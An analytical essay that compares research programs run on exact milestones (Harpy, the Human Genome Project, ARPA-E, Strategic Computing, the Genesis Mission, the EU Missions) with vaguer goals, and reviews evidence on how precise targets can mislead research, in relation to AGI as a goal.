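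Five main contractors built systems and four specialist groups supported them. Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, achieved the best results. Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* compared it with the advisers' specification.

| | Specification, 1971 | Harpy, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Connected, with no pauses between words | The same |
| Speakers | Many | Three men and two women |
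| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 training sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Language | Artificial grammar, narrow task | Requests for documents, with about 33 possible next words on average |
| Semantic errors | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About 28 million |

A semantic error means that the system misunderstood the request. If it mistakes "the" for "a" but finds the right document, it has made a word error but no semantic error. Harpy got every word right in 91% of 184 test sentences and the meaning right in 95%. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about three percentage points, so Harpy's semantic error rate was safely under the 10% limit for the five people tested, though so few speakers are weak evidence about everyone else. In a separate test on spoken digits, Harpy got 2% of words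 wrong, but the rate rose to 7% when Reddy's group replaced the speakers' individual sound templates with general ones and tested 20 people.

The computing budget limited the number of instructions, not the waiting time. Harpy needed about 84 million instructions for a three-second sentence. The university's older PDP-10 computer executed roughly 0.4 million a second, so an answer would have taken about three and a half minutes. The advisers had written the budget for a machine that could execute 100 million instructions a second, and were counting on computers to get faster.

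### How Harpy worked

Harpy came out of two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems. Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which posted guesses to a shared database called a blackboard and checked one another's. It got 69% of sentences wrong on average over a range of tasks. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, used a single network in which every path was one way of pronouncing a permitted sentence. It searched all the paths and calculated how probable each one was. Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong but ran five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I.

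Bruce Lowerre compared the two designs piece by piece in his 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*. For Harpy, he kept Dragon's network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one point in it to the next, and stopped searching every path. At each step, Harpy kept only the best path so far and those that scored nearly as well, a method now called beam search. If 33 words can follow each word, there are about 1.3 billion possible six-word sentences (33⁶). A program that keeps only the best 100 paths after each word examines fewer than 20,000 continuations. This makes the search short enough to finish, though it can discard the right sentence if the speaker mumbles the first word.

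Reddy thought the most important factor was that his group had built several throwaway systems instead of carefully planning a single one. A designer faced 10 to 15 choices with 3 to 10 options each, which he estimated allowed between a million and 100 million possible systems. The specification set the required result but not the method, so the group could be wrong a few times.

### Did a simple grammar count?

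Harpy passed partly because its grammar allowed so few sentences. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), a rival system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, accepted much freer English in questions about a travel budget. In a 1977 review of the program, the speech scientist Dennis Klatt reported that HWIM understood 44% of its test sentences and that an average of 196 words could come next at each point in a sentence, compared with 33 for Harpy. At those averages, HWIM had about 44,000 times as many possible six-word sentences to choose from.

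Reddy reported that Hearsay-II, his group's other late system, made semantic errors on 16% of sentences with Harpy's simple grammar and 26% with a richer one, even though the sentences came from its training data.

Harpy met the specification, which explicitly allowed an artificial grammar and a narrow task. But the advisers had set no minimum difficulty for the language, and DARPA had not worked out the details of the test at the start. Each team therefore chose its own task, grammar and speakers, and nobody could compare the scores directly. According to the National Research Council, nobody ever tested the system that SRI and the System Development Corporation were building together. Some researchers, and some of DARPA's own managers, concluded that the program had missed its objectives. Their complaint about the test was reasonable, but it applied to what the advisers had written in 1971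 rather than to Harpy.

### What happened to the money and the methods

DARPA ended the program without paying for the second five years. J.C.R. Licklider, one of the original advisers, later said that the project had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had produced no obviously good device to show people. The project lacked the last part of a milestone program, a promise that passing the test would bring more money.

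Other sponsors continued to support speech research. In *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application*, the proceedings of a December 1977 symposium, Breaux, Curran and Huff (1977) counted more than a dozen government agencies supporting voice technology and noted a shift from basic research to applications. DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984. This time its managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation rules beforehand, an early form of the common task method.

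Beam search and the blackboard both remained in use after the program ended. So did Dragon's probabilistic approach, the hidden Markov model, which Harpy had partly abandoned. James Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked on it together, took it to IBM and then to their own company, Dragon Systems. In 1997 the company released dictation software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, more than twice what Roberts had asked for in 1971. Harpy did best on the final test, but DARPA had paid for several approaches at once, so the more useful idea had time to develop. It might well have succeeded anyway, because Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM was also working on statistical methods.

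### The Human Genome Project

Human DNA is a string of about three billion chemical letters, called bases, and the Human Genome Project set out to read them in order. A National Research Council committee recommended the project in 1988, at a cost of about $200 million a year for 15 years. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy began it in October 1990 with a plan for only the first five years. They wrote new plans in 1993 and 1998 as they learned what the laboratories could do.

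Scientists could read only a few hundred bases at a time, so they started by mapping landmarks that would show where each piece belonged. Sequencing also had to become cheaper. At $5 a base, within the range of estimates in the late 1980s, one pass through the human genome would have cost $15 billion. At 50 cents a base, it would cost $1.5 billion, which fit the planned budget.

| Plan | Target | Outcome |
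|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Genetic map with markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart (one centimorgan is roughly a million bases) | Markers about 1 centimorgan apart, in 1994 |
| 1990 | Sequencing at $0.50 a base within five years | About $0.50 when planners reviewed progress in 1998 |
| 1993 | 80 million bases from all species by 1998 | 291 million, of which 180 million were human |
| 1993 | Capacity of 50 million bases a year by 1998 | About 90 million |
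| 1998 | Working draft of the human genome by the end of 2001 | Published in February 2001 |
| 1998 | Capacity of 500 million bases a year, at $0.25 or less each | Over 1.4 billion at under $0.09, in 2002 |
| 1998 | Complete human sequence by the end of 2003 | April 2003, with gaps |

The project's leaders reported most of these figures themselves, in *Science* in 1998 and 2003. The figures were easier to check than most self-reported results because the main laboratories had agreed in 1996 to put new sequence data online within a day.

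The Human Genome Project's intermediate targets for price and capacity were a better basis for forecasting its outcome than the share of the genome completed, since a laboratory that can read DNA cheaply and quickly will get through whatever remains. In October 1998, more than halfway through the project's 15 years, the laboratories had finished only about 6% of the genome, which made the project look like a failure.

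Results also affected who received money. The NIH's genome institute paid for pilot projects at six American centers in 1996, and in 1999 it concentrated its sequencing money on three. But the milestones don't explain all of the project's speed. In May 1998 Craig Venter announced that a new private company, soon named Celera, would sequence the genome within three years. A few months later the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and added the working draft. Both sides were also buying faster machines, which manufacturers had commercial reasons to develop.

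The leaders of the Human Genome Project needed a technical definition of "complete". They settled on sequencing 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome, with no more than one error in 10,000 bases. They exceeded this in 2003, when the sequence covered about 99% of that part but only about 92% of the whole genome. The rest was mostly long repeated stretches that the machines of the time couldn't put in order. A separate group of scientists filled in almost all of it in 2022.

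### What the sequence did for medicine

The targets in the table were exact milestones for the project's scientists, and none concerned patients. But politicians presented the project to the public mainly as medicine, with a vague goal. At the White House in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said it would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases.

Ten years later there was little sign of a revolution. Nina Paynter and colleagues tested whether 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease helped predict it, using data from about 19,000 women followed for 12 years. Adding the variants to the usual risk factors did not improve the predictions. Francis Collins, who had led the public project, wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that the consequences for clinical medicine had so far been modest.

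The case for the project has become stronger since then. Doctors routinely sequence patients with unexplained rare diseases and find the cause in a substantial minority of cases. In December 2023 American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits the control region of a gene called BCL11A. Researchers had connected that gene to the disease in 2007 and 2008 by searching for differences across whole genomes, which would have been very hard without a reference sequence. But common diseases usually involve hundreds of variants with small effects, and doctors couldn't work out how to treat these diseases from the sequence alone.

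Supporters and critics agree on what the laboratories delivered, so their dispute is over what the public had paid for. If Congress had demanded a medical milestone for 2003, such as a drop in deaths from heart disease, the project would have missed it. But without any promise of medical benefits, it might not have received $3 billion.

### Changing the milestones at ARPA-E

The speech and genome programs each had a few large targets. ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for risky energy research, negotiates separate milestones with every team it funds. The average award is $2.3 million. Program directors meet each team at least once a quarter and rate its progress green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed essential ones and may not recover.

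Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analyzed the agency's internal records from its first six years, and the National Academies relied on their work. Program directors rated projects each quarter, giving green 55% of the time, yellow 38% and red 7%. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. The true share is probably higher, because the database often missed changes to a milestone's wording or due date. On average, projects gained half a year and $200,000 in funding.

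Few projects ended early. The National Academies count 25 early terminations among 440 projects, or about 6%. They also report that only 234 projects had finished by the end of 2015, so the share among finished projects could be closer to 11%. Nearly all the terminated projects were rated red in their final quarter.

Other projects recovered from a red rating, as the table of what happened in the following quarter shows.

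| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

ARPA-E has no rule that ends a project automatically. About 39% of projects were rated red for at least one quarter. If two-thirds of those stayed red the next quarter, a rule against two reds in a row would have ended about 26% of all projects, several times as many as the agency stopped. Some of those projects would have been worth saving. The National Academies give the example of a lead researcher who falls ill for a few months, and some projects with consecutive red quarters recovered and ran to full term.

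When a team misses a milestone, the program director is supposed to find out what the team learned and may then move the date, lower the target or drop it. If a team meets its milestones too easily, the director may make later ones harder. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to good. Projects whose budget or schedule the staff had cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut.

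That finding suggests that the staff could recognize weak projects, but it doesn't show that changing milestones improved the research. The National Academies point out that ARPA-E didn't systematically record why milestones changed and had no comparison group of similar projects under fixed rules. A director who can rewrite a target may also do so to avoid admitting a failure. But most of these projects involved untried ideas, so their milestones were partly guesses about what would be possible.

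### AI Plus and the Genesis Mission

China and the United States both have large government programs for AI with some numerical commitments. Neither depends on anyone building AGI.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. The policy promotes the use of AI in six areas, including science, industry, consumer goods and public services. Its best-known target is for adoption of what the council calls new-generation intelligent terminals and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A plan for manufacturing followed in January 2026.

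President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, and its public aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. The Energy Secretary compared it to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to the American Institute of Physics. The order also sets a series of deadlines. For example, the department had to identify the computers available for the mission within 90 days and choose initial datasets within 120 days.

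| Program | Commitment | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus | Over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 | About 43% of people used generative AI at the end of 2025, which is a different measure |
| AI Plus | Over 90% adoption by 2030 | Not yet due |
| AI Plus, manufacturing | 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets and 500 model applications by 2027 | Not yet due |
| Genesis Mission | List at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days | 26 at first, 33 by November 2026 |
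| Genesis Mission | Seek to demonstrate its computing platform on one challenge within 270 days | Platform unveiled during the first year |
| Genesis Mission | Double scientific productivity and impact within a decade | No agreed measure |

The Chinese adoption target sets a threshold and a deadline, but the policy doesn't define what counts as adoption. If a phone with built-in AI features qualifies, the number will rise as people replace their phones, whether or not they use those features. If a third of owners bought a new phone each year and every new phone qualified, two-thirds of owners would count as adopters after two years, even if none of them used the AI features. The 43% figure, which comes from an official survey of internet use, is closer to a measure of what people actually do, but it leaves out factories and offices.

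The American order, as published in the Federal Register, requires the department only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability by August 21, 2026, subject to available funds, so the department could comply by trying. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that the department had unveiled the platform by the Genesis Mission's first anniversary. That is progress, but it does not show that the platform helps to solve any of the 33 challenges.

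Most of the mission's other reported achievements are inputs. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions, a new supercomputer, and $2.5 billion in computing and AI tools from partners. A $293 million call for proposals drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Graham (2026) reports in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the department added $159 million in second-phase awards in October. These figures show that the department can attract applicants and partners, but not yet whether American scientists discover more.

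Individual projects can have much more exact goals. A team led by Brookhaven National Laboratory aims to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second, which anyone with access to the system could check. The mission's goal of doubling scientific productivity can't be checked this way, because it would require growth of about 7% a year in a measure that isn't specified. If the measure is published papers, AI could double it by helping scientists write faster. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues instead divided the growth that ideas produce by the number of researchers, and found in 2020 that American research productivity had been halving about every 13 years. On their measure, the mission would have to reverse a decline that has lasted for decades.

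Funding is also uncertain. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) explained in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order can assign tasks but can't provide new funds. Other agencies have committed more than $5 billion, but both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion budget request for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that funding limits its scale. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he also disputes reports that his office is diverting money from other research. Congress could make later payments depend on results, but it would first have to decide which results to require.

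### A known route

These programs had very different subjects, but people set exact targets mainly where they could already see a way to reach them. The genome project is the clearest case. Frederick Sanger had published a practical way to read DNA in 1977, and laboratories had been using it for years. Finishing the genome still took much invention, but most of it went into making a known procedure faster and cheaper. AI Plus is similar, because officials want people to adopt technology that companies already sell.

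Speech understanding was a harder case. Reddy says researchers had almost no experience with connected speech in 1971, and the advisers gave the project only a moderate chance of success. To make the target plausible, the advisers cut Roberts's vocabulary by nine-tenths and allowed an artificial grammar. Their specification therefore reflected a good judgment of how far the field could get in five years, but it set a much smaller goal than Roberts wanted.

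ARPA-E funds work whose route is less certain, which helps explain why its staff keep changing the milestones. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that its approach suits mission-oriented research on "nascent S-curves". An S-curve describes a technology that improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. In the early, slow stage, a program director can tell which problem the team should work on next but can't reliably predict where the technology will be in three years.

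In 1971 nobody could have planned the steps to a cancer cure as confidently as the genome planners laid out theirs in 1990, because biologists didn't yet know that cancer could start in a person's own normal genes. A more exact target for 1976 would not have supplied that knowledge, but it might have directed the money to a smaller problem that doctors could solve, such as a particular childhood leukemia.

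### The successes people remember

Funders tend to set exact targets for problems that already look solvable, and such problems are more likely to get solved under any kind of goal. This makes it hard to tell how much the milestones themselves contributed. The genome project and the War on Cancer, for example, differed in the problems they took on as well as in how they managed research.

The comparison is further distorted because successful programs get written about more than failed ones. Suppose that 30 of every 100 milestone programs succeed, and that historians write about 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. Readers would then find 27 successes and 21 failures, and the success rate would appear to be 56% instead of 30%. This bias is probably smaller for large, vague goals, because a failed attempt to cure cancer or build a thinking machine makes a good story.

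Many programs have missed exact targets. In 1988 the member states of the World Health Organization resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. Cases fell by more than 99%, but the wild virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan 25 years after the deadline. The American government built the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, and planned to achieve fusion ignition there by the end of September 2012. Scientists first achieved it in December 2022. In both cases the target made it clear that the program was late, but the sponsors continued it.

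ARPA-E's records are better evidence than any list of famous programs because they include the projects that went badly. But they cover only one agency, which chose its projects from thousands of applications. A fair comparison would identify every program with either a vague grand goal or specified milestones before its outcome was known, then match programs by how well researchers understood the problem at the time.

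## How specified milestones can mislead research

Exact targets can do harm that is harder to notice than a missed deadline. A program may hit its target by neglecting something nobody measured, or a measure may lead researchers away from the result they want. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how this happens, and their findings bear on any proposal to replace the goal of AGI with precise ones.

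### When one task counts and another doesn't

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could measure part of the work and reward it. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Critics expect teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The test could do this harm even if it remained a perfectly accurate measure of basic skills, whereas Goodhart's law concerns a measure that loses its meaning when it becomes a target.

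In the simplest version of the model, suppose that a team at an AI lab spends t₁ hours a week making a system more capable and t₂ hours making it more reliable. The lab pays

w = b + a₁·t₁ + a₂·t₂

where b is a fixed salary, a₁ is the bonus for an hour of work on capability and a₂ the bonus for an hour on reliability. The work costs the team C(t₁ + t₂) in effort. Only the total matters, because an hour is equally tiring on either task. The team therefore divides its time only if a₁ equals a₂. If the lab can measure capability but not reliability, a₂ has to be zero, and any bonus for capability draws every hour away from reliability.

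Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do some work without a bonus. Suppose a team's cost of working is (t₁ + t₂ − 40)²/2, where t₁ and t₂ are its weekly hours on capability and reliability. On a fixed salary, the team will work 40 hours and divide them however its manager asks, such as 20 on each task. If the lab then sets the capability bonus a₁ at 10 per hour, the team will work 50 hours, the point beyond which another hour would cost it more than 10, and spend them all on capability. If the product is worth √(t₁·t₂), because nobody can use a capable system that always breaks down, its value drops from 20 to 0 even though the team is working harder. A larger bonus would make the team work longer, but it still wouldn't spend any time on reliability.

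This result is extreme because an hour on one task replaces an hour on the other exactly. A more general cost is

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + c·t₁·t₂ − 20(1 + c)(t₁ + t₂)

where c is the degree to which work on one task makes the other harder. Setting c to 1 gives the first example again, apart from a constant.

| How the tasks interact | Hours on capability and reliability, no bonus | Hours with a bonus of 10 for capability |
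|---|---|---|
| They compete completely (c = 1) | 20 and 20, if the manager asks | 50 and 0 |
| They compete partly (c = 0.5) | 20 and 20 | 33 and 13 |
| They help each other (c = −0.5) | 20 and 20 | 33 and 27 |

In the bottom row, a bonus for capability also makes the system more reliable. This could happen if the team builds a debugging tool that helps with both. Nobody has measured c for AI research. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did better on truthfulness but flattered users more, which is only weak evidence that capability helps some unmeasured qualities and harms others.

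Labs could measure reliability as well, but some other quality would still go unmeasured. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another on a steadier wage. A lab could do this by setting up a separate reliability team, though that team would still have to compete for chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

The model has one employer and one worker, whereas a research field has many funders, and scientists often do unrewarded work out of curiosity or to earn their colleagues' respect. But a field's time and money are also limited, so the basic tradeoff remains. The model also doesn't imply that vague goals are better. A company that says it is pursuing AGI but promotes people for raising benchmark scores also rewards one task and not others.

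### Goal-setting experiments

Psychologists have much more experimental evidence on precise goals, and most of it is favorable. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham spent decades comparing people who had a specific, difficult goal with people told to do their best. In a 1975 field study, Latham and J. James Baldes worked with Oklahoma log-truck drivers who usually loaded their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. After the researchers set a goal of 94%, the drivers reached about 90% within months, with no extra pay.

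In a 2002 review covering more than 100 tasks and 40,000 participants, Locke and Latham reported that specific, difficult goals raised performance by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. This means the average person with such a goal does better than about 66% to 79% of people told to do their best.

The advantage shrinks as tasks become more complex. Robert Wood, Anthony Mento and Locke pooled 125 studies in 1987 and found an effect size of 0.76 for simple tasks, such as pressing a button quickly, but 0.42 for complex ones, which included business games, engineering and scientific work. A truck driver already knows how to load more logs and mainly needs a reason to do it. But a scientist with a hard problem often doesn't know which method will work, and trying harder with the wrong one helps little.

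Gerard Seijts, Gary Latham and colleagues compared two kinds of specific goal in 2004, using a simulated mobile phone company. Some participants had to reach a particular market share, and others had to find a certain number of strategies for raising it. The second group ended with almost twice the market share, although its goal was to learn something rather than to reach a given share. An early-stage research program could set the same kind of milestone, for example by requiring a team to compare four methods before it promises a result from any of them.

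An effect of 0.42 is still an advantage, so these studies don't support the view that precise goals harm research in general. But most of them measure only performance on the task that the goal names. In 1990 Barry Staw and Richard Boettger gave students a paragraph with errors in grammar and content. Students told to correct the grammar fixed fewer content errors than students told to do their best. An experimenter who counted only grammatical corrections would have judged the specific goal a success and missed this effect.

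The experiments also cover only individuals and small groups, over periods from minutes to months. A research field can pursue a goal for ten years, and its funders can't rerun those years with a different goal to compare the results.

### Scientists with time to fail

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) comes closer to the conditions of a research field because it compares working biologists. It studied scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity that funds people and lets them choose their projects. HHMI appointed them for five years, made the first renewal fairly easy, and gave those it dropped time to wind down their work. The usual NIH grants required a detailed plan, came up for renewal sooner, and left less room for failure.

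The economists compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI group. After their appointment, the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier paper, after adjustment for age.

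The increase in flops is the most informative result because, together with the increase in hits, it suggests that the investigators took greater risks. If HHMI had merely picked scientists who were about to flourish, their worst work should have improved along with their best. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the investigators moved into newer topics.

HHMI gave its scientists more money and prestige as well as more freedom, however, and its selection committee may have noticed promise that publication records don't show. Manso and Florian Ederer avoided the selection problem in a 2013 laboratory experiment that randomly assigned people to different pay schemes for running a simulated lemonade stand over 20 rounds. Players had to experiment to discover that the default location wasn't the best one. By the last round, about 80% of those who earned a share of profits only in the second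 half had found the best location, compared with about 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those who shared profits from the start.

In both studies, early rewards for results discouraged people from trying something new. But the lemonade players whose profits counted later did better than those whose profits never counted, which supports judging results late. HHMI also reviewed its scientists and dropped some. It gave this freedom to people who already had outstanding records, and the same terms might produce less from average scientists. An ordinary NIH grant is also much looser than a milestone program with a pass mark and a judge, so comparing HHMI with NIH gives only indirect evidence about such programs.

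### Robots in a maze

The most radical evidence comes from a computer simulation in which ignoring the goal worked better than pursuing it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) bred small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Their program repeatedly tested and scored networks, then bred new ones from the highest scorers.

In one version, a robot scored better the closer it finished to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, it scored better the farther it finished from where earlier robots had stopped. The novelty score was the average distance to the nearest of those earlier stopping points:

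ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest recorded final positions. As a control, a third version scored robots at random. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

| Maze | Novelty search | Search for the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
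| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 tests to find a solution, while the search for the goal needed 56,334. The hard maze had dead ends that were close to the goal in a straight line. A robot stuck in one of them scored better than a robot partway along the correct route, so the program kept breeding from the stuck robots. Lehman and Stanley call this deception. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when people pull their fingers apart and loosens when they push them together.

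Scoring the robots by their distance from the goal along the corridors would have removed the trap, because each step on the correct route would have raised the score. But the researchers would have had to know the route to calculate that distance. The planners of the Human Genome Project could set good intermediate targets because they knew roughly which steps would lead to their goal. Someone who wants to cure a poorly understood disease doesn't know the steps, and can only judge progress by how close a result seems to a cure, much like scoring a robot by its straight-line distance from the goal.

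Novelty search failed in the maze with missing walls because robots could wander outside and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the corridors. Science also offers many ways to produce useless novelty. A chemist, for example, can make thousands of new compounds that nobody will ever use. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is no cure-all and that researchers must fit the measure of novelty to the problem.

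Stanley extends the argument beyond mazes in slides for a workshop on innovation. He describes pictures that people bred on a website by choosing the ones they found interesting. One of the pictures looked like a skull. When his group set a program to breed pictures toward that skull, 30,000 generations usually produced nothing like it, because the pictures on the way to the skull didn't look like skulls. He concludes that "the stepping stones almost never resemble the final product".

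That claim is too strong. The program had to hit one particular target, while the visitors could count any attractive picture as a success. They found a skull without being asked for one, and might also have failed if they had been asked. Stepping stones also sometimes closely resemble the final product. In speech recognition, for example, each system with a lower error rate resembled the one that eventually matched professional transcribers.

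### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year program on which it spent about $1 billion. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software and let uses emerge from them. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, didn't think he could sell this to Congress, so he added three military applications with dates and benchmarks. Kahn thought progress was too uncertain for such promises but eventually gave in. DARPA got its larger budget, so politicians will evidently fund specific goals as well as vague ones.

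The best-known application was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a self-driving vehicle the size of a small truck. According to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), it was supposed to drive on roads at up to 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990. Off the road, it was supposed to reach 5 km/h in 1987 and 10 km/h by 1989. These were good milestones by the usual standards, because anyone could check them by timing the vehicle.

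Cooper expected the applications to pull new technology out of the laboratories. But he had started the applications and the research at the same time, so the engineers at Martin Marietta, the company that built the vehicle, had to begin with equipment they could already buy. They also had to demonstrate progress regularly. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describes a "tyranny of the demonstration" in which fear of a public failure kept the engineers from trying many of the new ideas from the research. He concludes that the vehicle stifled technology and took money that DARPA might have spent better on research. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at about 20 km/h, and DARPA dropped it before the 1990 deadline.

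Carnegie Mellon University had meanwhile built its own vehicle, the NavLab, with money from the same program. The university was supposed to combine the work of eleven contractors into a vision system for Martin Marietta. Saul Amarel, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1985, encouraged it to focus on the NavLab instead. Researchers there could try unproven methods, including a neural network that learned to steer by watching a person drive. In 1995 a later NavLab car steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the pedals.

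The NavLab group had a practical goal too, so its success is not an argument against pursuing applications. It had more freedom to fail in private. The Harpy group, also at Carnegie Mellon, had similarly been able to discard several systems before its final test.

The vehicle's trouble was partly a management problem. Five DARPA offices ran parts of Strategic Computing, and nobody was formally in charge of the whole program. Roland notes that the vehicle office funded its own vision research while the computing office funded its own vehicle. Better coordination might have saved some of the money, even with the same speed targets.

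Demonstrations also did less harm in another of the three applications, the Pilot's Associate, which was meant to advise fighter pilots. In March 1988 Lockheed's version worked through a simulated flight, taking 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. The Good Science Project explains that nobody considered this a failure, because the planners had expected to need faster computers and thought they would have them by about 1990. The Air Force was pleased and ordered further development, but the system never entered service. The demonstration only had to show that the design worked, and speed could come later, whereas the land vehicle had to demonstrate speed to meet its targets.

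### Alzheimer's disease by 2025

The first US national plan on Alzheimer's disease, published in May 2012, aimed to "prevent and effectively treat" the disease by 2025. The plan set an exact date but didn't define how much a treatment had to help to count as effective. Like the 1976 deadline for conquering cancer, the date helped raise money. Annual NIH spending on the disease rose from about half a billion dollars in 2012 to more than $3.5 billion by 2023, although the later figure covers a wider range of dementias.

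Because results in patients came slowly, companies and regulators sometimes relied on a proxy, the amount of a protein called amyloid in the brain. In June 2021 the Food and Drug Administration approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed amyloid, even though one of its two main trials had found no benefit and none of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

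Lecanemab, which the FDA fully approved in 2023, had better evidence. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, patients who took it got worse by 1.21 points over 18 months on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points for those on a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. About 13% of the treated patients had brain swelling, compared with about 2% of the others. Neurologists disagree about whether patients and families would notice the benefit. Whether the government met the treatment half of its goal two years early depends on whether "effective treatment" means any proven slowing of the decline or a halt to it. By the end of 2025, no drug had been approved to prevent the disease.

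A short deadline also favors ideas that are already well advanced. In 2014, a prevention trial called A4 began enrolling healthy older people with amyloid in their brains. They were treated for about four and a half years, and results published in 2023 showed that the drug had not slowed their decline. A program with a 2025 deadline had time for roughly one such trial, and the drug it tested had to exist near the program's start. A scientist who proposed a new theory in 2016 could hardly have helped meet the goal as written.

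Drug companies and many leading scientists had bet on amyloid long before 2012, so it would be unfair to blame the deadline for the field's concentration on it. The extra money also paid for research on other causes, such as inflammation. Congress has since extended the national project to 2035.

### The EU Missions

The European Union tried to attach numerical targets to broad social aims. In 2021 it launched five missions within Horizon Europe, its main research program. They covered cancer, cities, adaptation to climate change, oceans and soil. By 2030 they were supposed to improve the lives of 3 million people affected by cancer, make 100 cities climate-neutral, and help at least 150 regions become resilient to climate change.

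How hard these numerical targets are to meet depends mostly on how their terms are defined. About 2.7 million people in the EU were diagnosed with cancer in 2020 alone. If better information for patients counts as improving a life, a modest campaign could reach 3 million people without curing anyone. If only longer survival counts, the target is very hard to meet. The city target has a similar problem. According to the OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies*, each selected city is in effect a mission of its own, with independently set goals. The number of participating cities is therefore a poor measure of how much they have cut their carbon dioxide emissions.

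In September 2022 Joep Roet, who advises Dutch research organizations in Brussels, described progress on Horizon Europe's missions as glacial. He thought that they had too little money and staff, and that officials wanted them to do too much at once. The missions were supposed to direct research, connect it with other EU programs, improve cooperation between departments and bring in national funds, all of which other parts of Horizon Europe were also trying to do. Officials had targets for 2030 but no control over hospitals, city transport or national budgets, so they could do little except coordinate.

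Roet was writing an opinion piece, roughly a year after the launch, and wanted to strengthen the missions rather than abolish them. The European Commission reviewed them in 2023 and kept all five. Firmer evidence on missions in general is only slightly more favorable. The OECD counted 241 active missions around the world in 2025 and found that governments were losing patience with slow results. Most of the climate missions it had studied improved on ordinary research policy but fell short of what national targets required. It also warns of "mission-washing", or officials calling ordinary projects missions.

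The EU's numerical targets probably didn't mislead many scientists, because they had too little effect on anyone's work. Kennedy's date for the Moon landing affected what engineers did each week because one agency could place the orders. The EU gave no one comparable power to pursue its targets.

### Precise goals or no objectives at all

Critics of AGI as a research goal can have opposite reasons for their criticism, even though they often seem to agree. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Gebru and Torres, and Goldfeder and colleagues all want goals that are easier to test. Lehman and Stanley, by contrast, argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the more likely measuring progress toward it is to mislead the search. On their view, a precise version of AGI could be worse than a vague one, because researchers could pursue higher scores and reach a dead end.

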